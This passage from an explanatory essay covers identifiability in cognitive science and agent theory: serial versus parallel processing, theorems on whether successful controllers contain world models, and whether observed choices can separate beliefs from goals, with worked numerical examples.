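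A serial and a parallel process can match exactly. Suppose a serial process completes each comparison in an exponentially distributed time averaging 38 milliseconds, a rate of *v* = 1/38 per millisecond. Suppose a parallel process divides the same total rate equally among its *n* comparisons, so that each runs at *v*/*n*. The first comparison then finishes after 38 milliseconds on average. The remaining *n* − 1 comparisons divide up the whole capacity, so the next takes another 38 milliseconds on average, and so on until all are done after an average of 38*n* milliseconds. The serial process has the same average and the same distribution of total times, so no number of trials in this experiment could distinguish the two.

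James Townsend was one of several psychologists who noticed the problem around 1970. In *A note on the identifiability of parallel and serial processes*, he worked out how far such processes can be identified, mainly for systems with exponential times, and suggested stronger tests. By 1976 he had proved that wide classes of serial and parallel models were equivalent. But many psychologists went on treating a straight line as proof of a serial process. In *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, Townsend (1990) complains that when researchers call a process serial by convention, "The 'as if serial' becomes 'the serial.'" He points out that it is much safer to infer a parallel process from level times. If times stay level as the list grows, the process is probably parallel, since a serial one would have to speed up by just the right amount to compensate.

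### Designs that separate them

Townsend also describes experiments that separate large classes of serial and parallel models. In one kind, the experimenter keeps the number of comparisons at two and makes each of them easier or harder. Say an easy comparison takes 40 milliseconds and a hard one takes 60, and the person has to complete both:

| | Both easy | One hard | Both hard |
|---|---|---|---|
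| Serial (sum of the two times) | 80 ms | 100 ms | 120 ms |
| Parallel (the slower time) | 40 ms | 60 ms | 60 ms |

The second difficulty adds as much time as the first in the serial process, but none in the parallel process, because the person is already waiting 60 milliseconds for the other comparison. Real times vary from trial to trial, so the second difficulty would add some time in the parallel process, but less than the first.

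The test assumes that each change affects only its own comparison. This isn't true with the shared pump, because enlarging one bucket can delay the others, and the time to fill them all depends only on their total volume. A parallel process of that kind would therefore also produce the serial pattern in this experiment.

Stopping a pump halfway through filling six buckets shows whether it fills them one at a time or all at once. If it fills them one at a time, three will be full and three empty; otherwise, all six will be half full. Similarly, an experimenter can interrupt people while they are still identifying several letters and look at their mistakes. If they were working on one letter at a time, at most one should be partly processed, so they should rarely mistake more than one for a similar-looking letter. If they were working on all the letters at once, they should make several such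 mistakes. Townsend notes that a hybrid process, which switches between letters before finishing any of them, would produce the same mistakes as working on them all at once.

In 2004 researchers applied the design with easy and hard comparisons to Sternberg's task. Five people each remembered a list of two nonsense words, then judged whether a test word was one of them. The comparisons were harder when the words sounded alike. One person's response times fitted a serial process whether the test word came 0.7 or 2 seconds after the list, and another's fitted a parallel process at both delays. The other three looked serial after the short delay and parallel after the long one. If the researchers had averaged everyone's times, they would have concluded that people search their memories serially.

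## Does successful control show that a system has a model of what it controls?

An observer can know how well a system performs without knowing anything about its parts. If a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees in all weathers, the observer might naturally suppose that it contains some sort of model of the room. Since 1970, engineers and mathematicians have proved several theorems in which successful control implies a model, but the theorems don't all define "model" in the same way.

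### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) presented a theorem that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, that is, have the same structure as that system. Designers had regarded making a model as one option among many, and the theorem was supposed to show that it was necessary. Conant and Ashby inferred that a living brain, to the extent that it regulates successfully and efficiently for survival, must learn by forming models of its environment.

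They count a regulator as successful if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. Suppose the weather is cold, mild or hot, and a regulator can heat a room, cool it or do nothing. The room then reaches these temperatures:

| | Cold | Mild | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 20° | 28° | 36° |
| Do nothing | 12° | 20° | 28° |
| Cool | 4° | 12° | 20° |

The best regulator heats when it is cold, does nothing when it is mild and cools when it is hot, so the room is always at 20 degrees. Acting at random would not improve its control. If it sometimes heated in cold weather and sometimes did nothing, the temperature would vary more than it has to. It could choose at random between two actions with the same result, such as using a gas heater or an electric one, but the requirement of simplicity rules out this kind of randomness too.

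The proof therefore yields a deterministic policy, which assigns one action to each state of the weather. Conant and Ashby call this a model because the actions correspond to the states. But a deep cellar might stay at 12 degrees in any weather without regulation, and its best and simplest regulator would always do nothing. Nobody could learn anything about the weather from that constant policy. Even the policy for the room, which pairs cold weather with heating, is not a world model, because it doesn't specify what would happen if the regulator heated the room on a mild day. Virgo and colleagues add that Conant and Ashby's title is too broad, since the theorem covers only regulators that are not needlessly complex.

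A more specific result from control theory is the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976. Roughly, if a controller completely cancels a lasting disturbance, and still does so when the system's own properties change a little, it must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. Suppose a steady headwind exerts a force *d* on a car. If the cruise control adds thrust *ke*, proportional to the shortfall in speed *e*, the car settles where *ke* = *d*, so it always runs a little slow. If the controller instead keeps a running total of the shortfall and sets the added thrust by that total, the total keeps changing until the shortfall is zero, and by then the added thrust equals *d*. The running total can hold a constant value, which matches the constant wind. To cancel gusts that rise and fall in a regular rhythm, the controller would need an oscillator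 with the same rhythm. These components are internal counterparts of something in the world, but the principle applies only when cancellation is complete, which few animals achieve at anything.

### A thermostat's beliefs

Virgo and colleagues wanted a theorem that covers every good regulator, including the many simple creatures and robots that seem to manage without a model. They define a model differently, in terms of beliefs.

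Take a thermostat that can only be on or off. Each minute, the room warms by one degree if the thermostat is on and cools by one degree if it is off. When the room reaches 22 degrees, a signal switches the thermostat off, and when it reaches 19 degrees, another signal switches it on. Otherwise it stays as it was. Its job is to keep the room between 19 and 22 degrees, and it will do so for ever if it starts in one of six situations:

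- on, with the room at 19, 20 or 21 degrees;
- off, with the room at 20, 21 or 22 degrees.

Each of these leads to another of the six a minute later. If it started switched on at 22 degrees, the room would overshoot to 23.

An observer can read this list as the thermostat's beliefs. When the thermostat is on, it "believes" that the room is at 19, 20 or 21 degrees, and when it is off, 20, 21 or 22. These beliefs change much as a reasonable person's would. Someone who thought the room was at 19, 20 or 21 degrees and then heated it for a minute would expect 20, 21 or 22. If the signal for 22 didn't come, she would conclude that the room was at 20 or 21. The thermostat's belief is vaguer because it still includes 19, but Virgo and colleagues let an agent forget things as long as it doesn't rule out a temperature that she would still think possible. If the signal did come, she would conclude that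 the room was at 22, which is one of the temperatures the thermostat believes possible when it is off.

There is a proof that an agent can keep the situation acceptable from some starting point if and only if an observer can assign it beliefs about its environment that update consistently and always imply that its goal is met. The proof is short because the beliefs are just the list of safe situations, sorted differently. The result also holds when an organism regulates its own body temperature, and even then the beliefs are about the environment.

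The theorem makes few assumptions, although it covers only deterministic systems that change in discrete steps. But because it is an "if and only if", to attribute these beliefs to an agent is only to say that the agent can succeed. A doorstop, for example, regulates a door but has a single state, so its one "belief", that the door is somewhere acceptable, never changes. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and contrast it with that of a detective, whose beliefs would change with every clue. The observer also has to choose what counts as the agent, what it is trying to do and how it is supposed to be doing it. The theorem therefore guarantees that a successful agent can be described as if it had these beliefs, but finding out whether it predicts anything still requires examining how its states change.

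### Agents that can pursue many goals

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model. An agent that can look again doesn't need to store a description of what it saw, and Brooks thought that all intelligent behaviour could arise from loops of perception and action without explicit representations. For example, a cart can steer towards a lamp using a light sensor on each side, each wired to the opposite wheel. The wheel further from the lamp turns faster, so the cart turns towards the lamp. If someone moves the lamp, the cart turns again, though it never recorded where the lamp was.

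But the cart can only do one thing. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask what an agent needs to pursue many different goals. They agree that agents built without an explicit model now generalise across a wide range of tasks, which seems to support Brooks. But they prove that if such an agent is good enough at enough goals, anyone who knows its policy can work out the environment's transition probabilities. A transition probability is the chance that a given action in one state leads to a given next state, so a table of them is a world model.

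The environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change. The agent always sees which state it is in. It follows a goal-conditioned policy, a rule for choosing its next action based on its history and a goal. A goal might be "go to the kitchen eventually, then turn on the dishwasher in the next step". Goals can also offer a choice, as when a maintenance robot may either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, *n*, is the number of sub-goals the agent must meet in sequence.

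The failure rate δ measures how far the agent may fall short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with a δ of 0.1 must achieve it with probability at least 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The theorem assumes this holds for every goal up to depth *n*. It assumes nothing about how the agent works or learned, except that the agent doesn't choose at random.

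### Reading a probability from a choice

Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door with probability *p* = 0.7, after which the door shuts again. An observer who doesn't know *p* gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can press a red button and then have the door open exactly *r* times in ten pulls of the lever, or press a blue button and then have the door open exactly *r* + 1 times in ten pulls. The agent can't influence how often the door opens, so it can only bet on the more probable number, and the button it presses first shows the observer its bet.

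| *r* | Chance of exactly *r* | Chance of exactly *r* + 1 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.103 | 0.200 | blue |
| 6 | 0.200 | 0.267 | blue |
| 7 | 0.267 | 0.233 | red |
| 8 | 0.233 | 0.121 | red |

With *N* trials, the second chance divided by the first is

((*N* − *r*) / (*r* + 1)) × (*p* / (1 − *p*)),

which is below 1 once *r* is greater than (*N* + 1)*p* − 1. Here that is 6.7, so an optimal agent switches from blue to red at *r* = 7. The observer can reason backwards. An optimal agent would prefer seven openings to six only if *p* is at least 7/11, and seven to eight only if *p* is at most 8/11. The midpoint is 7.5/11, or about 0.68, which is close to the true value. More trials would narrow the range.

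This form of the probe comes from *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Richens and colleagues instead have the agent choose between "at most *k*" openings and "more than *k*". An optimal agent switches to "at most *k*" when that becomes the more likely outcome. In the example this also happens at seven, since the chance of at most six openings is 0.35 and of at most seven is 0.62. Their procedure subtracts a half from seven and divides by the number of trials, which gives an estimate of 0.65.

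If the agent isn't optimal, its switching point is less informative. An agent with a δ of 0.2 might bet on eight openings rather than seven, because the chance of eight, 0.233, is more than 80 per cent of the best chance, 0.267. It would then switch at *r* = 8, giving an estimate of 8.5/11, or 0.77. It couldn't switch too early, though, because betting on six would give it only 75 per cent of the best chance.

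Theorem 1 puts a limit on the error for any failure rate below 1. If p̂ is the estimate, then

|p̂ − *p*| ≤ √( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Each trial involves two sub-goals and the first button press adds one, so ten trials make a goal of depth 21. For the lever, an agent that always does as well as the best agent reveals *p* to within 0.145 with ten trials and 0.014 with a thousand. Even an agent with a δ of 0.9, which may do only a tenth as well as the best agent, would reveal *p* to within 0.046 if that δ held for a thousand trials. So agents that can achieve longer goals must encode more accurate information about the environment.

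An agent that succeeds at its goals may still know little about rare events. An optimal agent would bet on no openings in ten pulls, rather than one opening, whether the door opened once in a thousand pulls or once in twenty. An observer could conclude from these bets only that the probability of opening, *p*, is no more than 1/11, and the agent could be perfect at all goals of this length without distinguishing the two cases.

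### Agents that only look one step ahead

Theorem 2 is about myopic agents, whose goals must all be met immediately after their first action. However well such an agent performs, we can't use its policy to bound any single transition probability.

Suppose the agent has two levers and wants the door to open immediately. If both levers are equally likely to open it, either choice is optimal, whether the probability is 0.1 or 0.9. Whatever the agent does for any immediate goal would also be optimal in a world where all its actions have the same effects, and in such a world the door could open with any probability. An observer who assumes that the agent is optimal and sees it pull the left lever learns that the left lever is at least as likely to work as the right one, but not how likely either is to work.

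This is compatible with Brooks's kind of agent. A rat that walks towards a lamp only needs to know which step takes it closer. The theorems conflict with his view when agents can combine many steps in any order they are asked to. Even then, the conflict is limited because he was arguing against explicit representations, and Theorem 1 doesn't require the information to be explicit.

### The experiment with twenty states

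Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of their procedure on a computer-generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents on each amount of random wandering, from 500 to 10,000 steps, and asked them to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures.

For goals of depth 10, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.066 for those with 10,000. At depth 600, these errors fell to 0.155 and 0.031, with almost all of the improvement coming before depth 100. This pattern would be expected if deeper goals allow the agent's beliefs to be recovered more precisely, but those beliefs are slightly wrong.

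Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's assumption with a δ below 1. The procedure still recovered something close to the true transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone, which suggests that it requires good performance only on average. But the experiment doesn't test whether agents without an explicit model acquire an implicit one, because every agent was built to learn a table of these probabilities and plan with it.

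### Information in a policy

Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes a world model, but they are clear that this does not prove the agent uses the model to plan. They also make no claim about what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

A lookup table like Ned Block's could list the best action for every history and every goal up to some depth. Someone who put the either-or questions to this table would recover the transition probabilities as accurately as from an agent that calculates its chances, because the two have the same policy and the procedure uses only the policy. In the sense of "encode" that the theorem supports, the table encodes a world model, even though no part of it represents the door or the chance that the door opens. The theorem does establish that whoever filled in the table must have got the information from somewhere. To find out whether an agent itself makes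 predictions, a researcher would have to look at how it produces its choices.

The theorem also requires far more than a behavioural record. With 20 states and five actions, there are 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. If each one takes ten questions, the observer needs 20,000 first choices, all from an agent that has learned nothing from the earlier questions. Starting each search in the middle of the range reduces the number of questions, but the observer still has to ask about goals the agent might never have pursued on its own. A behavioural record covers only the goals the agent happened to have. For example, a rat in Tolman's maze wanted food, and nobody could ask it to press a red button if it would rather have the door open seven times than eight.

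The observer also cannot determine the agent's competence from a record of its behaviour. The failure rate is measured relative to the best possible agent, and she generally cannot know how well that agent would do without knowing the transition probabilities she is trying to find. She therefore has to assume the agent is competent or establish this in some other way. Inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, requires a known environment and infers the agent's goal from its policy.

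Richens and colleagues describe a variation that assumes the agent chooses nearly as well as possible according to its own model of the world, whether or not that model is true. The same questions then recover the agent's model. An agent that wrongly thought the door opened one time in five would switch at *r* = 2, and the estimate would be 2.5/11, or 0.23. This variation comes closer to what psychologists want to know about an animal, but it assumes that the animal has a model, which is what is in dispute. Leonard Savage's earlier theorem also assigns beliefs to an agent whose preferences are consistent enough, without implying that the beliefs are true.

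They also suggest that their result could explain how imagination and similar abilities evolved. Biologists have proposed special causes, such as uncertain food supplies or complicated social lives. In their account, an animal that has to solve simple navigation problems the first time, because a mistake could kill it, already needs a world model, which can also support the other abilities. This is possible, but the theorem applies to an animal only if it is competent at enough goals, and natural selection favours competence only at goals that come up in the animal's niche. Those goals can be very few, as with a tick that only needs to wait for butyric acid.

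### Worlds the agent can't fully see

Theorem 1 assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in and never randomises. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions and narrows the range of goals that the agent must be good at. Acting at random doesn't let an agent avoid learning about its environment. Removing the two assumptions makes the result more relevant to animals, which rarely see everything that matters and don't always act the same way in the same situation.

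*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers what an agent must remember when it could be in any of several worlds and isn't told which. Suppose two worlds look the same at some point that every successful agent is likely to pass through, but require different actions there. An agent that does nearly as well as possible in both worlds must have different memories in each when it reaches that point. This extends Moore's reasoning about the rat that turns left or right at the same junction depending on where it came from. The theorem also covers agents that are slightly imperfect and act partly at random, and it gives a minimum for how different their memories must be.

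Memories can differ without amounting to a model, since the difference could be a single remembered fact, such as "the controls are reversed today". Yamin and colleagues prove separately that someone could approximately reconstruct the local transition probabilities from an agent's memory if that memory contains enough to predict how well the agent would do on a set of test goals about the next state. Good behaviour on ordinary goals doesn't guarantee that the memory contains this information.

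This was tested in a small simulated world called ForkWorld, where a corridor leads to a fork and the agent has to reach either the upper or the lower end. In half of the cases the controls for "up" and "down" are swapped, which the agent can discover only by trying one of them. An agent without memory can't succeed more than half the time. The memoryless network succeeded in only 19 per cent of tests, because training on both versions taught it conflicting responses that often left it failing to settle on a direction at the fork. Its score therefore reflects the training as much as the theorem. A network that could see its last few positions and actions succeeded in 88 per cent of tests, and networks with longer-lasting memory succeeded in 75 to 78 per cent.

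The researchers then checked whether they could tell from a network's internal activity if the controls were swapped. On the first visit to the fork, they did no better than chance with any network, since none had any evidence yet. When a network with memory came back after trying one arm, they were right at least 97 per cent of the time. They could also predict the next position of one of these networks at the fork with an error of 17 per cent using its activity, compared with 46 per cent without it. The memoryless network's activity didn't improve the prediction.

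### When the world changes

An agent that copes with changes to the world itself may need to know more than transition probabilities. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that does well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model, which specifies what causes what. In 2025, Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result to problems that involve a sequence of decisions.

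Richens and colleagues explain that adapting to new worlds requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the old one. Suppose that a rat presses a lever and, in the next moment, a light and a buzzer either both come on or both stay off. Either the light triggers the buzzer or the buzzer triggers the light. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases, so the rat can plan equally well for any goal without knowing which it is. But if an experimenter removes the bulb, a rat that wants to hear the buzzer needs to know, because pressing the lever will no longer work if the light triggered the buzzer.

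### Competence in pieces

The weakest point in applying Theorem 1 to real agents is the assumption that one failure rate holds for every goal up to a given depth. Lu and colleagues prove that this assumption can't hold at every depth for an imperfect, deterministic agent whose choices depend only on its goal and the current state. For any failure rate below 1, there is some goal, perhaps a very long one, at which such an agent does worse.

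Small faults can add up over a long goal. If an agent does 99 per cent as well as the best agent on each sub-goal, it does about 37 per cent as well on a goal made of 100 of them (0.99¹⁰⁰), and less than 1 per cent as well on one made of 500. This matters for the claim that long enough goals reveal any probability as exactly as one likes, because the error in Theorem 1 depends on (*n* − 1)(1 − δ). If 1 − δ shrinks like 0.99ⁿ, that product peaks at about 36 when *n* is near 100 and then falls. For the lever with *p* = 0.7, the guaranteed error would never get below about 0.11.

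The proof by Lu and colleagues doesn't cover agents that remember what they have done. This is a serious restriction, because an agent that has to clean the kitchen, then the living room, and then return to its charger needs to know how far it has got. Hardly anyone would expect a real animal or robot to be equally good at everything, but the proof of Theorem 1 needs competence only at the either-or goals that the observer asks about. An agent could therefore fail at many other goals and still reveal a great deal.

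Lu and colleagues build on this by certifying one transition at a time. They choose goals for which the best possible success rate depends only on the probability of that transition, such as the bets on how often the door will open. They ask the agent about every value of *r* and use its answers to calculate the range that must contain the true probability if the agent's failure rate on these goals is at most δ. If an agent switches at *r* = 7 in ten trials, the range is 0.64 to 0.73 when δ is zero and 0.61 to 0.75 when δ is 0.1. They certify the transition if the true probability falls within the range.

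The examiner therefore has to know the true probability already, or have a good estimate of it from a simulator or past data. The method can check whether an agent is right about a door the examiner understands, but the examiner can't use it to learn about an unfamiliar door. A single certificate is also weak evidence of a model. An agent that always switched at 7 out of habit would pass for any transition whose true probability was near 0.68. Passing for many transitions with very different probabilities would be much stronger evidence.

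For certified transitions, the estimate obeys a different limit from the one in Theorem 1:

|p̂ − *p*| ≤ 1 / (2(*n* + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + (δ / (1 − 2δ)) × *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, which is faster than in Theorem 1, but the second doesn't shrink at all. For the lever with a δ of 0.1, the new limit can't fall below 0.026, whereas the limit in Theorem 1 is about 0.015 after a thousand trials if δ is still 0.1. As Lu and colleagues say, the new limit is better when the agent is nearly perfect and the goals are of moderate length.

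Another experiment used a maze with 625 cells. The agent reliably fetched a key and unlocked a door when these were placed at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when a pen and paper were placed at transitions that had failed certification. As in the experiment with 20 states, the agent planned with an explicit model it had learned from random walks. The test shows that certification finds the accurate parts of a known model.

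Outside the certified transitions, fitting a model to an agent's choices can be seriously misleading. Lu and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.3) that if an agent performs badly on some set of goals, it is possible to construct a false model of the world in which the same policy performs well. The false model must differ from the real world in at least one transition probability, by an amount that depends on how badly the agent performs and shrinks as the goals get longer. An agent that switches at *r* = 2 does badly if the door opens 70 per cent of the time, but its bets would be perfect if the door opened 20 per cent of the time. The agent may believe that the door hardly ever opens, but it may also have the right probability and calculate badly, or prefer to press the red button.

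## Can beliefs be told apart from goals by watching choices?

Choices depend on both beliefs and goals, so different combinations of the two can often explain the same choices equally well. For example, an agent that presses a red button too often may wrongly believe that the button opens a door, or it may just like pressing the button.

### Two people who bet alike

Suppose a friend offers Anna and Ben bets on whether it will rain this evening. Anna thinks the probability of rain is 0.8, and a pound is worth the same to her whether or not it rains. Ben thinks the probability is 0.5, but he will need a taxi if it rains, so a pound is worth 1.6 units to him in the rain and 0.4 if it stays dry. To value a bet, each of them multiplies its payout in each kind of weather by the probability of that weather and by what a pound would then be worth, and adds the results.

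| Bet | Value to Anna | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| £10 if it rains | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.5 × 1.6 × 10 = 8 |
| £10 if it stays dry | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.5 × 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| £5 either way | 4 + 1 = 5 | 4 + 1 = 5 |

They agree about every other bet too, because a bet that pays *x* pounds in the rain and *y* pounds in dry weather is worth 0.8*x* + 0.2*y* to both. Only the product of probability and worth affects their choices, so someone who gave rain a probability of 0.1 would also bet like Anna if a pound were worth 8 units to him in the rain and about 0.22 in dry weather.

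### Savage's theorem

In 1954 Leonard Savage proved a theorem that seems to show that choices can separate beliefs from goals. *Context-Dependent Utilities* (Gaifman and Liu, 2015) describes his framework, in which an act assigns a consequence to each possible state of the world. If a person's preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms, there is a probability for every set of states and a utility for every consequence such that the person always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. One axiom, the sure-thing principle, requires that if two bets pay the same in dry weather, a preference between them depends only on what they pay in the rain. The probabilities are unique, and the utilities are unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

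An observer could find Anna's probability of rain by offering her a choice between £10 if it rains and £10 if she draws a red ball from an urn. If she is indifferent when 80 of the 100 balls are red, her probability of rain is 0.8. But Ben would also be indifferent with 80 red balls. The urn gives him £10 with probability 0.8 whatever the weather, and a pound is worth one unit to him on average, so the urn bet is worth 8 units to him, the same as the bet on rain. The observer would wrongly conclude that Ben's probability of rain is also 0.8.

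The theorem yields a single probability only because Savage represents people as assigning each consequence the same value in every state. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* calls this an implicit assumption. Ben's bets can't reveal that it is false in his case, because his preferences are the same as Anna's and satisfy the same axioms. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler propose axioms for people whose utilities depend on events. Preferences alone don't determine a unique set of probabilities in their representation, so they give an economic reason for singling one out.

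An observer can still learn more by changing the situation. If the friend pays for Ben's taxi in advance, a pound should be worth the same to him in any weather, and he should start betting as if rain had a probability of 0.5. Anna should go on betting as before. This experiment tells them apart, provided that a paid taxi changes what money is worth to Ben but not what he thinks about the weather.

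### Is a representation a fact about the mind?

Even if we assume that money is worth the same whatever the weather, the theorem shows only that Anna's preferences can be represented by probabilities. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, points out that the same preferences are consistent with degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless we assume that people maximise expected utility. For example, suppose Cara measures her confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is certainty. Her confidence is 8.2 that it will rain and 2.8 that it won't. These add to 11 rather than 10, so they can't be probabilities multiplied by 10. But if she subtracts 1 from each number and divides by 9 before she weighs a bet, she gets 0.8 and 0.2 and bets exactly like Anna.

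Cara and Anna may not differ in any way that matters. *Realism and representations in decision theory* asks whether such alternatives describe different psychologies or are just notational variants. Cara's scale looks like a notational variant, because we can translate it into Anna's without changing anything else about Cara. Anna and Ben differ in more than notation, since they would answer differently if asked about the weather, and only one of them cares about the taxi.

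Meacham and Weisberg, in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that representation theorems don't establish what degrees of belief and utilities are. One reason is that people often violate the axioms the theorems assume. If having a degree of belief just meant having preferences that satisfy those axioms, most people would have no degrees of belief. If the definition also covered people who come close to satisfying them, several slightly different sets of beliefs and utilities might fit a person's choices about equally well.

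### What the complete class theorem says

A theorem that Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s is sometimes summarised as saying that any behaviour is optimal under some prior. This is a mistake. Wald's complete class theorem is about decision rules, which specify what to do after each possible observation and may involve chance. It takes as given how costly each action is in each state of the world, and how probable each observation is in each state. The risk of a rule in a state is its average cost there. One rule dominates another if its risk is never higher and is lower in at least one state, and a rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it. If there are finitely many states, then for every admissible rule there is a prior π under which no other rule has a lower average risk,

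Σ π(*s*) × risk of the rule in state *s*.

With infinitely many states the theorem needs further conditions, and some admissible rules are only limits of rules that are optimal under a prior.

Suppose food is under one of two cups, and a mark appears on the correct cup 80 per cent of the time. A jay may look under one cup, and a wrong choice has a payoff of −1.

| Rule | Risk if the food is on the left | Risk if the food is on the right |
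|---|---|---|
| Choose the marked cup | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Always choose left | 0 | 1 |
| Choose at random | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Choose the unmarked cup | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The first two rules are admissible. Choosing the marked cup is optimal if the prior probability of "left" is between 0.2 and 0.8, and always choosing left is optimal if it is 0.8 or more. The other two rules are not optimal under any prior, because choosing the marked cup does better wherever the food is. So the theorem does not make every behaviour rational, and even an admissible rule may reveal only a range of priors.

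A jay that chose the unmarked cup might still be behaving sensibly. It might think that the mark usually appears on the wrong cup, or it might want the empty one. The first explanation changes the likelihood and the second changes how much the jay values each outcome, but the theorem holds both fixed. An observer who may change these as well as the prior can explain any choice the jay makes.

### A goal for every policy

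McGregor and colleagues describe a system by its full policy. They represent its supposed beliefs and goal with a "teleo-environment", an imaginary environment that responds to the system's actions and sometimes emits a success signal that the system can't detect. A policy is optimal for a teleo-environment if no other policy is more likely to achieve success there at least once. If a system's policy is optimal in this sense, an observer may consistently say that the system believes it is in that environment and wants that kind of success.

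It is easy to describe any system as acting optimally for some goal, given some beliefs. In an environment where success never occurs, every policy succeeds with probability zero, so every policy is optimal. Even a doorstop can then be described as acting optimally while believing that nothing it does will bring success.

An observer might want a description of a system's supposed beliefs and goal that fits only that system, and so predicts exactly what it does. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that this is possible if and only if the system's policy is deterministic. To see why a deterministic policy always has such a description, imagine a toy robot that follows a fixed rule in an environment that sends it random inputs. As long as the robot has always followed the rule, it has a 50% chance of succeeding at each step. Once it breaks the rule,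 it can no longer succeed. The robot's own policy eventually succeeds with probability 1. Any other policy would break the rule after some sequence of inputs, and since any sequence might occur, its probability of success is lower.

A policy that involves chance can't be the only optimal one. If a rat turns left or right on the toss of a coin, its probability of success is the average of the probabilities for always turning left and always turning right. If those two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the coin gives 0.5, and always turning left is better. If they are equal, all three policies do equally well.

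McGregor and colleagues call this a "no-go theorem" of a sort. It means we can't recognise agents from outside by some special way they behave, since a deterministic clock is uniquely optimal for some goal, just as a deterministic chess player is. They also admit that their framework can't show which descriptions are better than others. They doubt that it would ever be useful to explain a real agent by saying it believes it must act exactly as it does. By Dennett's standard, that description reveals no pattern, because it is as long as a list of everything the system would do.

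An assumption about the mechanism can make more policies identifiable. In a simple version of the absent-minded driver problem, a driver wants to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he always turns off, he takes the wrong exit, and if he never does, he misses both. If he turns off with probability *q* at each exit, he succeeds with probability *q*(1 − *q*), which peaks at 0.25 when *q* is a half. Tossing a fair coin at each exit is the only optimal policy for a driver without memory. An observer who knows that the driver has no memory can explain the driver's random behaviour by his goal.

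The framework also shows how a goal can distort the beliefs that an observer infers from choices. Suppose an agent needs to succeed only once and can't tell whether its first step succeeded. If it did, which has probability 0.9, the agent is now in world X, where action A brings success. If it failed, the agent is in world Y, where action B brings success. The agent should choose B, because if it is in X it has already succeeded and its next action doesn't matter. An observer would see it act as if it were certain of being in Y, although a well-informed agent would give Y a probability of 0.1.

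### Inferring rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning infers only the goal and takes the environment as known. It represents the goal by a reward function, which gives a number for each state. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed that many reward functions usually make the same policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere makes any policy optimal, just as the hopeless world does. In a less trivial case, a rat runs along four squares and stays on the last. It would do this if only the last square gave a reward, of 1 per step. If the rat values rewards 10 per cent less for each step of delay, it would also do this if the second square gave 0.5 per step as well, because from there staying for ever would be worth 5 and running on would be worth 8.6.

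Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward under which the agent's policy beats the alternatives by a clear margin, and preferring simpler rewards. These criteria single out one reward, but they come from the observer. The experimenter could learn more about the rat by blocking the corridor after the second square. A rat that likes the second square will stay there, but a rat that cares only about the last square has no reason to.

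All this assumes that the agent chooses well. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that a preference for simpler explanations can't replace this assumption. They treat a policy as the result of a reward and a planner, which is a rule that turns rewards into actions. A rat that always runs to food might want food and plan perfectly. It might hate food and always choose the worst plan for avoiding it. Or its planner might ignore rewards and always send it to food, in which case the rat could want anything. All three descriptions predict the same behaviour in every situation.

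Preferring simpler explanations of behaviour doesn't rule out the strange ones. If we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program, a rat that hates food and chooses the worst action takes only a slightly longer program to describe than a rat that likes food and chooses the best. The program only has to swap "best" for "worst" and reverse the sign of the reward. Describing a planner that ignores rewards takes little more than describing the policy itself. Armstrong and Mindermann also argued that the description we would consider correct for a human, with real preferences and a particular set of biases, is likely to be more complicated than these.

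The argument is strong against inferring goals from a policy and simplicity alone. But biologists can also draw on what they know about how animals evolved. It would be very surprising if natural selection had produced a rat that wanted to starve but always acted against that goal, and this is a good reason to reject the description.

### Changing how well people can see

Experimenters make progress in separating beliefs from goals when they assume a structure for the mind and vary something that should affect only one part of it. A Bayesian observer model of perception combines a prior, a likelihood that depends on how noisy the senses are, and a loss function that specifies how bad each error is. Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014), in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, warned that different combinations of these can produce indistinguishable behaviour.

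Suppose that two people point at lights to the left or right of straight ahead. Each senses the light at some angle *m*, which is correct on average but noisy. The first person expects lights to be near the centre. If her prior has variance σ₀² and her sensory noise has variance σ², the best estimate is

*m* × σ₀² / (σ₀² + σ²).

If σ₀² is four times σ², she points at 0.8*m*. The second person has no expectations, but dislikes the effort of turning. He minimises his squared error plus β times the square of the angle he turns, so he points at *m*/(1 + β). If β is 0.25, he also points at 0.8*m*. When the light is at 10 degrees, both will point at 8 degrees on average, and their pointing will vary by the same amount from trial to trial, so more trials of this kind can't tell them apart.

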